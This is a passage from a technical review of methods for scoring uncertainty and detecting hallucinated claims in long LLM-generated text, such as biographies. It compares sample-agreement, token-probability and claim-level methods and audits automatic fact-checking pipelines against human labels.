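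| Entailment | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| Prompt | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

Counting words beats question answering in every column and BERTScore in all but the hard cases, even though both of those methods try to compare meaning. It also needs the least computation of the five variants. The entailment and prompt variants are much better overall, although BERTScore slightly outperforms entailment on the hard cases.

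When Manakul and colleagues averaged over all the words in a sentence instead of using the rarest one, the results were worse, and they also declined with longer runs of words. Names, dates and places that the model invented are rare in the samples, but an average consists largely of words such as "the" and "was", which appear in every sample whether or not the facts agree. Mean pairwise ROUGE-L has the same weakness as the average, so the success of the unigram variant does not carry over to it.

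The unigram variant also needs many samples. Its performance took longer to level off than that of the other variants, and it still fell short of the prompt variant, which had a passage correlation of 0.731 with only four samples per passage and GPT-3 used to evaluate its own text. The prompt variant requires one model call for each pair of sentence and sample, or 38,160 calls for this dataset at 20 samples.

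These figures come from a 2022 model that got nearly three in four sentences at least partly wrong. It invented 32 of the 238 passages outright, and these are probably easy to tell from accurate ones, which would raise the passage correlations. The hard cases are a better guide to mixed text. On them, the unigram variant closes only 16% of the gap between chance and a perfect score, compared with 33% for the prompt variant. The labels also apply to whole sentences, so they don't show which part of a partly false sentence is wrong.

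### Pairwise overlap in a benchmark of 46 scores

The standard pairwise score does poorly on long text in a more recent comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Agnimo, Korba and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on three models from 2023: two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral 7B. They computed mean pairwise ROUGE-L and BLEU over ten samples per prompt. Two of their four tasks are long-form, but only one has human labels.

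| Task | Output | How the researchers decided that a response was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and descriptions based on supplied text, about 194 tokens | Human annotators marked at least one unsupported passage |
| LongWiki | Long answers from memory, with 19 to 39 claims on average | An LLM checked each claim against Wikipedia, and the combined score fell below 0.5 |
| PreciseWikiQA | Short answers from memory | An LLM judge compared the answer with a reference |
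| NonExistentRefusal | Replies to questions about invented things | An LLM judge found that the model had accepted the false premise |

The next table shows the AUROC for several of the scores, averaged over the three models. LUQ is a score for long text that averages an entailment model's outputs over all pairs of samples. Token count is the length of the response.

| Score | RAGTruth | LongWiki | PreciseWikiQA | NonExistentRefusal |
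|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ROUGE-L | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise BLEU | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

On short answers, pairwise ROUGE-L is almost as good as semantic entropy. This fits the formula above, since changing a fact changes a large part of a short answer. On LongWiki, both methods are barely better than chance. Agnimo and colleagues applied semantic entropy to whole responses, so nearly every sample ended up in a group of its own. LUQ does better because it counts partial agreement.

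One family of scores in the benchmark can compare answers by either their words or their meanings. It treats the samples as a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and estimates how many separate groups the network contains. Agnimo and colleagues computed the links once from an entailment model's contradiction predictions and once from shared vocabulary. The contradiction version had the higher AUROC on all four tasks, with 0.65 against 0.58 on LongWiki and 0.68 against 0.65 on PreciseWikiQA. Comparing meanings therefore helped, and it helped more on long answers than on short ones.

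On RAGTruth, both lexical scores are worse than chance, so the responses with errors tended to come from prompts whose samples overlapped more. LUQ is also worse than chance, at 0.37, so counting words cannot be the whole problem. Length may contribute. For the larger Llama model, the share of responses with an error rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, and longer texts may overlap more because they share common words or a set format.

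RAGTruth poses another difficulty because its annotators judged responses already in the dataset, while the pairwise score uses only the ten new samples. The score therefore measures how much a model's answers to a prompt vary, not whether the judged response is typical of them. The same is true of any score that averages over pairs of samples, which is one reason such a score cannot show which claim in a biography is doubtful. Manakul and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each sentence of the response with the samples.

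The low figures for NonExistentRefusal may have a simpler cause. A model can word a correct refusal in many ways, and this variation raises lexical uncertainty. Descriptions of invented things may follow a common pattern, which lowers it. The published averages do not confirm this explanation.

The LongWiki labels also measure more than truth. If a response makes $m$ claims and $s$ of them have support in Wikipedia, its score for $s \le 32$ is

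$$F_1@32 = \frac{2s}{m + 32},$$

because Agnimo and colleagues combine precision, $s/m$, with the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. A response with ten claims, all of them true, scores 20/42, or 0.48, and counts as wrong. An uncertainty score that correctly rated such a response as reliable would lose marks for it. Few responses may be that short, since the model that wrote least still averaged 19 claims, but a low AUROC on this task does not measure factual errors alone. The researchers also relabelled the responses with a different LLM judge, which accepted more of them, and found that the comparison between uncertainty scores stayed the same.

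### How comparisons of meaning fail

Comparing meanings is better than measuring word overlap only if the comparison recognises when two answers state the same fact. Hoche and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons often fail to do this. They separate each uncertainty score into a measure of how similar two answers are and a rule for combining these measurements into one number. Earlier research mostly improved the rules and borrowed the similarity measures from models built for other tasks.

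Hoche and colleagues tested the borrowed comparisons on pairs of answers to questions from NQ-Open. For one set, a language model rewrote 1,000 correct answers so that only the key fact changed, for instance by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. Another set paired the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest. The last column of the table gives the scores from a comparison they trained themselves.

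| Pairs of answers | Same fact? | Borrowed comparison | Its mean score | Trained comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and altered copy | No | Sentence embeddings | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Correct and incorrect answers with the same last four words | No | The model's internal activations | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

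Sentence embeddings are vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence, and two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Contradictory answers had an average similarity of 0.91, while a full sentence and the bare reference it matched had a similarity of only 0.36. Word overlap fails in much the same way. In the paper's illustrations, the Darwin and Wallace sentences have a ROUGE-L of 0.85, while "Charles Darwin" and a 14-word sentence that names Darwin as the author have a ROUGE-L of 0.25.

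The entailment model's low scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.29 for equivalent answers would not distort a ranking if contradictory answers scored near zero, but Hoche and colleagues do not give the entailment model's score for their altered copies. Low scores do matter for semantic entropy, which depends on grouping equivalent answers together. If equivalent answers of different lengths are put in separate groups, a model that consistently gives the same answer looks uncertain.

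The new comparison was trained on answers by Llama 3.1 8B that an LLM judge had labelled correct or incorrect. Two correct answers to the same question served as an example of agreement, and a correct and an incorrect one as an example of disagreement. Using wrong answers to the same question as the examples of disagreement gave a mean AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.705 for answers to unrelated questions. Wrong answers to the same question often share most of their wording with the right one, so the comparison has to learn to pick out the fact that differs.

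Hoche and colleagues then substituted the trained comparison into existing uncertainty scores. They tested three text models and three models that also accept images, each on three datasets, with labels from an LLM judge. The best resulting score had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing score. The mean for semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and results improved in 120 of 126 individual cases. The prompts did not limit answer length, which probably made the entailment model's weakness more visible. The tests did not include a lexical score, so they do not show how much the trained comparison improves on ROUGE-L.

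All of these tests used questions with a single answer, about either text or images. The trained comparison learns to ignore everything except the fact that answers the question. If a question asks for an author, for example, the year of publication is irrelevant. In a biography of Marrant, every such detail is a claim that may be false, and no single fact determines whether two biographies agree. To use the comparison on biographies, researchers would first have to break the text into questions, as Farquhar and colleagues do for semantic entropy.

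### Agreement without truth

Even a perfect comparison would measure only whether answers agree, not whether they are correct. Hoche and colleagues illustrate this with two paraphrases that name Paris as the capital of France and two that name Madrid. Their trained comparison gives the Paris pair a similarity of 0.975 and the Madrid pair 0.980. Both scores are right, because the answers in each pair agree. But a model that answered "Madrid" every time would get the lowest possible uncertainty from semantic entropy. If it always used the same words, it would also get the lowest possible uncertainty from pairwise ROUGE-L.

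Consistent errors limit how well agreement can separate correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose all of a model's correct answers are perfectly consistent, and so is a share $r$ of its wrong ones. The consistent wrong answers then tie with the correct ones, so the AUROC of an agreement score cannot exceed $1 - r/2$, even if the score ranks all the other wrong answers as more uncertain. If 40% of the wrong answers are consistent, the limit is 0.80. Word-overlap scores can do even worse, because a false answer in fixed wording will look more certain than a true answer that the model phrases in several ways.

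Disagreement between samples is also an imperfect sign of error. The samples may leave out a true claim, as with Marrant's orchids, and a question with several correct answers can produce samples that differ but are all true.

Manakul and colleagues provide a rough measure of what agreement missed in their data. They repeated the prompt variant with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article in place of GPT-3's own samples. The passage correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.859, and the result on the hard cases rose from 0.532 to 0.653. The result for false sentences as a whole hardly changed, from 0.934 to 0.936. Most of GPT-3's errors in these biographies were apparently inventions that varied from sample to sample, which agreement can detect.

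## Benchmarks of sentence-level and claim-level uncertainty scores

Fine-grained methods score each sentence or claim separately, so they can show a reader which statement in a biography to distrust. Bouchard and colleagues sorted the methods that rely on agreement between samples into four families and tested all four on answers from five models. The methods' scores separated true from false better for claims than for sentences, but a language model had labeled both as true or false.

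### Four ways to score a sentence or claim

The simplest method takes a unit $s$ from the original answer and uses an entailment model to compare it with each of $m$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ in full. The unit's confidence is the average result:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s).$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, introduced this score for sentences, with

$$\eta(y_j, s) = \frac{p_e}{p_e + p_c},$$

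where $p_e$ is the probability that the sampled answer entails the sentence and $p_c$ the probability that it contradicts it. The third possible verdict, that it does neither, drops out of the formula. Their variant LUQ-Atomic does the same for claims.

Dropping the neutral verdict can raise a claim's score when a sample leaves the claim out. Suppose one of the sampled biographies of Ilse Marrant does not mention orchids, and the entailment model gives the orchid claim 0.04 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.95 for neutral. LUQ's formula gives 0.80, whereas $p_e$ alone gives 0.04. Zhang and colleagues ignored neutral verdicts because neutral sentences generally don't affect whether an answer is factual. Bouchard and colleagues tried both versions on claims, and $p_e$ alone had the higher AUROC for every model on both of their datasets. Claims that the other samples omit were apparently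 false more often than the rest, although the orchid claim is true.

Entailment models handle long texts less well than single sentences. A related method therefore splits the sampled answers too, and compares each unit only with its best match in every sample:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s' \in \delta(y_j)} \eta(s', s),$$

where $\delta(y_j)$ is the set of units in $y_j$. LUQ-Pair, also by Zhang and colleagues, is the version for sentences. Because the two texts now have similar lengths, $\eta$ can also be BERTScore or the similarity of two sentence embeddings. The method can fail when a sample spreads the evidence over two sentences, since neither of them entails the unit by itself. It is also expensive for claims. With about 25 claims per answer and ten samples, it needs 10 × 25², or 6,250, comparisons per prompt, so Bouchard and colleagues used it only for sentences.

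Farquhar and colleagues' long-form semantic entropy turns claims into questions. The question method extends this approach to sentences and to other measures of agreement. Bouchard and colleagues generated six answers per question and compared one of them with the other five. Farquhar and colleagues also included the original claim in the comparison, but Bouchard and colleagues' formula leaves it out. If the biography gives Marrant's birth year as 1911 and the model answers "1914" six times, the formula gives the 1911 claim high confidence even though all six answers contradict it.

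*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the graph method. The method splits several sampled answers into claims, uses a language model to merge duplicates, and links each claim to every answer that entails it. A claim's degree is its number of links. Dividing the degree by the number of answers gives the share of answers that support the claim, which is the same as the simplest method with yes-or-no verdicts. Closeness centrality also accounts for the rest of the graph. It is one divided by the average distance, in links, from the claim to every other claim and answer.

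Suppose answer A says Marrant was Belgian, directed the garden in Antwerp and described two orchids. Answer B contains only the first two claims. Answer C says she was Belgian and born in Bruges.

| Claim | Answers that contain it | Degree | Average distance | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrant was Belgian | A, B, C | 3 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| She directed the garden in Antwerp | A, B | 2 | 2.17 | 0.46 |
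| She described two new species of orchid | A | 1 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| She was born in Bruges | C | 1 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

Only one answer supports the orchid claim and only one supports the Bruges claim, so their degrees are equal. Closeness ranks the orchid claim higher because answer A has more in common with the other answers than answer C does.

### Results for claims and for sentences

Bouchard and colleagues used prompts for 500 biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, and drew ten samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded each claim and sentence against the subject's Wikipedia article, so "correct" means that one language model found support in one article. The researchers dropped claims the model classed as subjective but kept all the sentences.

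The table shows the results for biographies. The AUROC columns give the best score from any family, and the text below explains the last column.

| Model | Claims correct | Sentences correct | Best AUROC, claims | Best AUROC, sentences | Effective claims per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 0.800 | 0.678 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 0.759 | 0.694 | 2.5 |
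| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 0.783 | 0.695 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 0.727 | 0.652 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 | 68.6% | 41.1% | 0.794 | 0.716 | 2.4 |

On the science and geography questions, the best AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.72 for claims and between 0.57 and 0.67 for sentences. Across both datasets, each model's best claim-level AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, and no sentence-level AUROC exceeded 0.716.

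The figures of 72% for correct claims and 46% for correct sentences can both hold if a sentence is correct only when all of its claims are. If each of a sentence's $k$ claims is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the share of correct sentences is $p^k$. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, $0.723^{2.4}$ is about 0.46, so the two figures fit a model with about 2.4 independent claims per sentence. The fit is approximate because the claim figure excludes subjective claims, which remain in the sentences.

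The real number of claims per sentence was about 4.9, including subjective ones. If those claims had been independent, only 20% of the sentences would have been correct. Errors must therefore cluster, partly because of how sentences are split into claims. An example in the splitting prompt turns one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into three overlapping claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held this post for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the first is false, so are the other two. On the science and geography questions, the effective number was only 1.8 to 2.0, although there were 4.6 to 6.6 claims per sentence.

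A smaller share of correct sentences does not by itself lower the AUROC, but correct and incorrect sentences are harder to tell apart because a sentence with one wrong detail resembles a fully correct one. Sentence labels are also less reliable than claim labels. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims and 400 sentences from each of four models. Gemini had marked half of these correct. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences.

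The formula for independent label errors gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement was 91.8% on claims and 81.5% on sentences. If GPT-4o's verdicts were all correct, the measured AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.68 would correspond to true values of 0.86 and 0.78. The gap between claims and sentences would shrink from 0.12 to 0.08, so noisier sentence labels could explain about a third of it. This is only an illustration, because GPT-4o also makes mistakes and the two models may share some of them.

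### Whether the more complex methods help

Comparing each claim with whole sampled answers always gave an AUROC within 0.01 of the best score's. It needed about 250 comparisons per prompt, a third as many as the graph method. Most of the benefit of sampling came from the first three samples, and using more than five usually added less than 0.01 to the AUROC.

Jiang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for closeness. With ten answers per biography prompt, its AUROC was 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Llama 3, compared with 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83 for degree. The difference from Bouchard and colleagues' results may come from ties. Degree counts yes-or-no verdicts over ten answers, so it can take only eleven values and many claims get the same score. When Jiang and colleagues broke the ties by adding the model's stated confidence, degree's AUROC rose to 0.88 for GPT-3.5. Bouchard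 and colleagues averaged entailment probabilities, which rarely tie, so closeness may have had less room for improvement.

The two studies also tested different sets of claims. Jiang and colleagues pooled the claims from five answers per prompt, four of them random samples. Some of those claims appeared in only one sample and may have been easy to recognise as false. Both studies used a language model to label claims against Wikipedia pages, and Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo. On a third dataset, Natural Questions, closeness with ten answers was at most 0.01 better than the simple count, but Jiang and colleagues warn that the automatic grader wrongly rejected more claims there.

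The evidence on best-match comparison is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that LUQ-Pair consistently outperformed LUQ. On Bouchard and colleagues' biographies, however, the best sentence-to-sentence score had a lower AUROC than the best sentence-to-answer score for all five models. On their other questions, the best sentence-to-sentence score had a slightly higher AUROC for three models and a lower one for two.

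### When a claim is too small to question

The question method did worst on claims, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues explain this with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time. The method would count that variation as uncertainty. Other questions have different problems, since "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers and "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer.

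The full sentence lists all five professions, so the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. This may be why the question method worked better on sentences than on claims for all five models in the biographies, although sentences were harder for the other methods. On the science and geography questions, it worked better on sentences for only two of the five models. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with larger units called factoids, which can contain several claims. This doesn't show that unit size caused the difference, because Bouchard and colleagues also left the original claim out of the agreement score.

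A claim can also be too large. *IUQ* (2026) gives the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", which a language model might return as one claim even though it contains a date and a place. In this method, an interrogator asks the model several questions about each claim in its answer, so one can cover the year and another the city. This compensates for incomplete splitting, but it would not solve the problem with Katherine Ryan, because every open question about her profession would still have several correct answers.

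### Token probabilities and a check with people

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues compute Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) from the probabilities the model gave to alternative words as it wrote. CCP needs no extra samples or questions. They argue that a model can be unsure about which fact to state next, how to phrase it, or what the fact is, and that only the last kind of uncertainty suggests an error.

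To isolate it, they replace a word with each of its likely alternatives and use an entailment model to compare the result with the original text. Alternatives that entail the original have the same meaning. Alternatives that contradict it give another value for the same fact. The remaining alternatives belong to some other fact, and the formula ignores them:

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}.$$

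Suppose that after "She studied at", a model gives probability 0.45 to "Leiden", 0.05 to the old spelling "Leyden", 0.20 to "Ghent", 0.10 to "Utrecht" and 0.20 to "night". CCP counts "Leyden" together with "Leiden" because they mean the same, and excludes "night" because it does not name a place. The CCP of "Leiden" is therefore 0.50/0.80, or 0.63. The method could also handle Katherine Ryan's professions if the entailment model classifies "writer" as compatible with "actor".

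A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the CCP values of its words, with function words such as "the" counted as 1. Longer claims therefore still tend to get higher uncertainty scores. If every content word has a CCP of 0.9, a claim with three content words has an uncertainty of 0.27 and a claim with six has 0.47. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

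Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies generated by seven models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and it outperformed the other scores they tried. Most of their labels came from FActScore, Min and colleagues' automatic claim-by-claim procedure, but they also used human evaluation, which supported using the automatic labels to compare uncertainty scores. Based on the human evaluation, they call their system for flagging doubtful claims "competitive" with a fact-checking tool that consults outside sources.

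Bouchard and colleagues did not compare Gemini's correctness labels with human judgements. Two of them checked by hand how 15 answers had been split into claims. Only one of the 410 claims misstated the answer it came from, and 13 others made no sense without their context. This suggests that the splitting was good, but it doesn't show whether Gemini judged the claims correctly.

### From claims to whole answers

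Claim scores can also be averaged to judge a whole answer. The table shows how strongly several averages correlated with factual precision in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. Each range covers the five models. The last two rows are for scores that compare whole answers without splitting them.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, by claim | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
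| Closeness, by claim | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Questions, by claim (non-contradiction) | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Entailment, by sentence | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERTScore, whole answers | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| Non-contradiction, whole answers | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |

On biographies, splitting answers into sentences and averaging their scores did worse than using BERTScore on whole answers. Splitting into claims did better, but the advantage was only 0.01 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to sentence-level scoring. Bouchard and colleagues describe averaging the labels as well as the scores. If they compared sentence scores with the share of correct sentences, the target would be coarse, with only six possible values for a five-sentence answer.

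The methods ranked differently on science and geography. BERTScore and the average of the sentence entailment scores lost most of their usefulness there. The question method was poor at separating individual claims, with an AUROC that never exceeded 0.59, but it did relatively well on whole answers. For all five models, its average correlated with factual precision more strongly than the claim entailment score did.

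LUQ also scores whole answers. It treats each sample in turn as the original, averages the sentence scores and subtracts the result from 1 to get an uncertainty score. On biographies by six models, this score's correlation with factual precision ranged from −0.60 to −0.85, where more negative is better. Word overlap between whole samples had correlations from −0.38 to −0.70. It was almost as good as LUQ for GPT-3.5, at −0.68 compared with −0.71, and it beat semantic entropy for two of the three models tested with both. Zhang and colleagues measured factual precision with FActScore, which had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgements in a small check they ran.

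Averages can hide poor calibration on single claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models on three datasets and found that models that seemed well calibrated on whole responses were poorly calibrated on single claims. Suppose half of a model's claims have a confidence of 0.9 and 60% of them are true, while the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and 80% are true. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.7, but the calibration error for claims is 0.3. The paper also reports that using claim-level confidence improved calibration for whole responses.

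Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration at the claim level either. PageRank, another graph score, had an AUROC of 0.77 on the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash but an expected calibration error of 0.71. PageRank values sum to 1 across all the claims and answers in the network, so each value is tiny and the error is close to the share of correct claims, 0.72.

Poorly calibrated scores can still help filter an answer. Jiang and colleagues remove claims with low confidence and have a language model write a new answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. By these figures, filtering removed about four in five of the false claims, but also more than a third of the true ones.

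### Ranking within one answer and across answers

Researchers usually calculate AUROC on claims pooled from many answers, so most of the pairs it compares come from different answers. A score can therefore reach a high AUROC just by separating subjects on which the model is less accurate from the rest, even if it can't distinguish false claims from true ones within a given biography.

Suppose a model writes ten claims about a famous person, nine of them true, and ten about an obscure person, three of them true. An uncertainty method scores every claim about the famous person 0.9 and every claim about the obscure person 0.4. These scores can't separate true claims from false ones within either biography, so the AUROC for each is 0.50. Pooling the claims gives 12 true and 8 false ones, which form 96 true-false pairs. The scores order 63 pairs correctly and tie on 30. Counting each tie as half,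 the pooled AUROC is 78/96, or 0.81, slightly above the best claim-level result in Bouchard and colleagues' study.

Real data have the same kind of pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that models wrote more accurately, and with lower uncertainty, about people who appear more often in Wikipedia. This may be why comparing undivided answers works so well on biographies, and why the question method could rank whole answers well but single claims poorly. Neither Bouchard and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues reports the AUROC within single answers, so their figures don't show how much of the performance comes from differences between subjects.

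### Tasks with exact answers

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* reports both kinds of ranking. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv built the SALT benchmark from tasks that each have one correct long answer, which a program generates along with the problem. The six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products of matrices, predicting the output of Python code, deducing truth values from logical formulas, translating DNA into its complementary letters, and listing all the words of a certain kind in a text. Together they contain about 54,800 atoms, the smallest parts that have their own meaning, such as one entry of a matrix. Atoms are grouped into lines, such as the rows of a matrix.

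Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models using token probabilities and stated confidence rather than agreement between samples, so their results do not directly test Bouchard and colleagues' four families. When atoms were pooled across outputs, confidence separated correct from incorrect atoms significantly less well than it separated correct from incorrect lines. Within single outputs, the AUROC for atoms was between 0.45 and 0.70 for many models, often close to chance. The labels contained no grading errors that could have caused this.

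The advantage of lines over atoms seems to contradict the advantage of claims over sentences. Length may explain the difference, though Amit and colleagues do not test this. The best confidence score for ranking in SALT was the sum of the log probabilities of a unit's tokens, which tends to fall as the unit gets longer. Longer units can also be more likely to contain an error. If each matrix entry independently has a 90% chance of being right, a row of two entries is right 81% of the time and a row of ten only 35%. A score that falls with length can therefore separate correct rows from incorrect ones without detecting which entry is wrong. Bouchard and colleagues' sentence scores don't add up uncertainty over words this way.

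Their rule for matching atoms may also make confidence look worse. It compares the answer with the key position by position, so if a model leaves out one item in a list, every later item shifts and can count as an error, even though the model may have good reason to be confident in it. When Amit and colleagues used an algorithm that allows for gaps, measured precision rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule because an item in the wrong place is often a real mistake, as in a matrix. They mention position as one possible reason for the gap between atoms and lines.

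An experiment on the DNA task suggests why errors can cluster. Each letter of the correct answer depends only on the input, so changing an earlier letter of the model's answer does not change what should come next. Amit and colleagues changed letters a model had already written, then had it rewrite the next one. Replacing correct letters with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 0.23 on average, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 0.12. If something similar happens in prose, claims in the same answer would depend on one another, as the sentence figures suggest.

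Models trained to reason before answering produced more correct units but ranked units less well by confidence. The relative drop in AUROC is 23% in the main text but a median of about 5% in an appendix. Bouchard and colleagues used two Gemini models that also reason by default, and found no meaningful loss of performance in agreement-based scores. They did not vary the amount of reasoning, so their results cannot rule out an effect.

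### Label noise and the step to prose

Amit and colleagues also calculate how much label noise would affect AUROC in a benchmark without exact answers. For random errors and equal numbers of correct and incorrect units, their average loss matches the formula of Ielanskyi and colleagues. They add a worst case, in which the errors fall on the units that affect the AUROC most and can change it by up to about twice the share of wrong labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, that is 0.20, whereas random errors would lower an AUROC of 0.80 by only 0.06. Unlike the average loss, the worst case is as large for weak scores as for strong ones. Random errors lower the AUROC somewhat more for biography claims, which are not evenly divided between correct and incorrect. With 72% of claims correct, as for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the loss in this example would be 0.08.

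SALT removes this source of error by excluding much of what makes prose difficult to score. Its tasks have one correct wording and a fixed order, and the model cannot choose which facts to include. They mostly test whether a model can compute or copy accurately, rather than whether it remembers facts about a person. A matrix task has no equivalent of a true but rarely mentioned claim, such as the one about Marrant's orchids.

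Amit and colleagues checked whether the ranking of confidence scores carried over to two other benchmarks. At the line level, the rank correlation for AUROC was 0.68 with AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but agreement with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, was weak. SALT shows that confidence scores can fail to find errors within an output even when every label follows an exact rule. Because neither of the other benchmarks consists of long factual prose, the results don't show how often this happens in biographies.

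## Human audits of claim-by-claim factuality scores

A biography has no single reference answer to grade against, so studies of uncertainty in long text usually take their correctness labels from a decompose-then-verify pipeline, which splits the text into claims and checks each one against evidence. Such a pipeline can split the text badly, miss relevant evidence or misinterpret it. Researchers have compared several pipelines with human judgements, but many of these comparisons use averages, which can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

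### Three pipelines and their human checks

FActScore was the first of these pipelines to be widely used. Min and colleagues designed it to score individual claims because a single label for a sentence is often wrong about part of it. ChatGPT's biographies had 4.4 claims per sentence on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach beyond biographies with SAFE. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both pipelines extract every statement in a text, including opinions and hypothetical examples that can't be verified. Their pipeline, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims.

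| Pipeline | Splitting | Evidence | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every fact in each sentence | Wikipedia | Freelancers labelled claims in biographies by three systems |
| SAFE | FActScore's prompt, then steps that resolve vague references and remove irrelevant claims | Google, with search queries written by a language model | Comparison with FActScore's human labels |
| VeriScore | Checkable claims only, read with up to three sentences before and one after | Up to ten Google results, with the claim as the query | Three annotators compared claim lists and verified 320 claims |

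For FActScore, pairs of freelancers labelled a tenth of the biographies. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which answers using a search engine.

SAFE's verdicts matched those of FActScore's annotators on 72% of the claims. Wei and colleagues examined a sample of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76% of them. The human labels therefore contained many mistakes, and the 28% disagreement rate overstates SAFE's error rate. If both sides were right wherever they agreed, SAFE would be right on 93% of the claims (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%). But the sample excludes claims that both sides got wrong. If a tenth of the shared verdicts were wrong, SAFE's accuracy would be 86%.

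FActScore's annotators and SAFE also used different evidence. The annotators checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. If a true claim is missing from Wikipedia, "not supported" is the correct label for the annotators and "supported" is the correct label for SAFE. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore come from having more evidence rather than judging it better. The result also covers only biographies, as Song and colleagues point out.

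VeriScore's human check had two parts. In the first, annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. The instructions favoured VeriScore because annotators had to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce. The researchers also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

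In the second part, the annotators checked 320 claims against search results. They judged that the results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for 135. VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported", so 94% of the claims with that label were inconclusive. A study that tests uncertainty scores against such labels is partly testing whether the scores can predict missing evidence.

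FActScore's "not supported" label also covers several different kinds of case. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the relevant page, where a true fact of that kind should have appeared. Five were subjective, and three were annotation errors.

Researchers still use these methods. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

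### How wrong verdicts can give a right average

The biography of Ilse Marrant makes eight claims, of which six are true and two give wrong dates. Suppose a pipeline accepts both wrong dates because it finds web pages that repeat them, and rejects two true claims, that she studied at Leiden and that she described two orchids, because it finds no page that mentions either. It accepts six of the eight claims, so its factual precision is 0.75, the same as the human figure, even though four of its eight verdicts are wrong.

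This may not matter when comparing models, because the errors cancel. But an AUROC depends on which claims are labeled wrong. The consistency scores for Marrant's biography had an AUROC of 0.67 with the true labels. This pipeline labels only the claims about Leiden and the orchids as wrong. Those claims scored 0.3 and 0.8, and the AUROC rises to 11/12, or 0.92.

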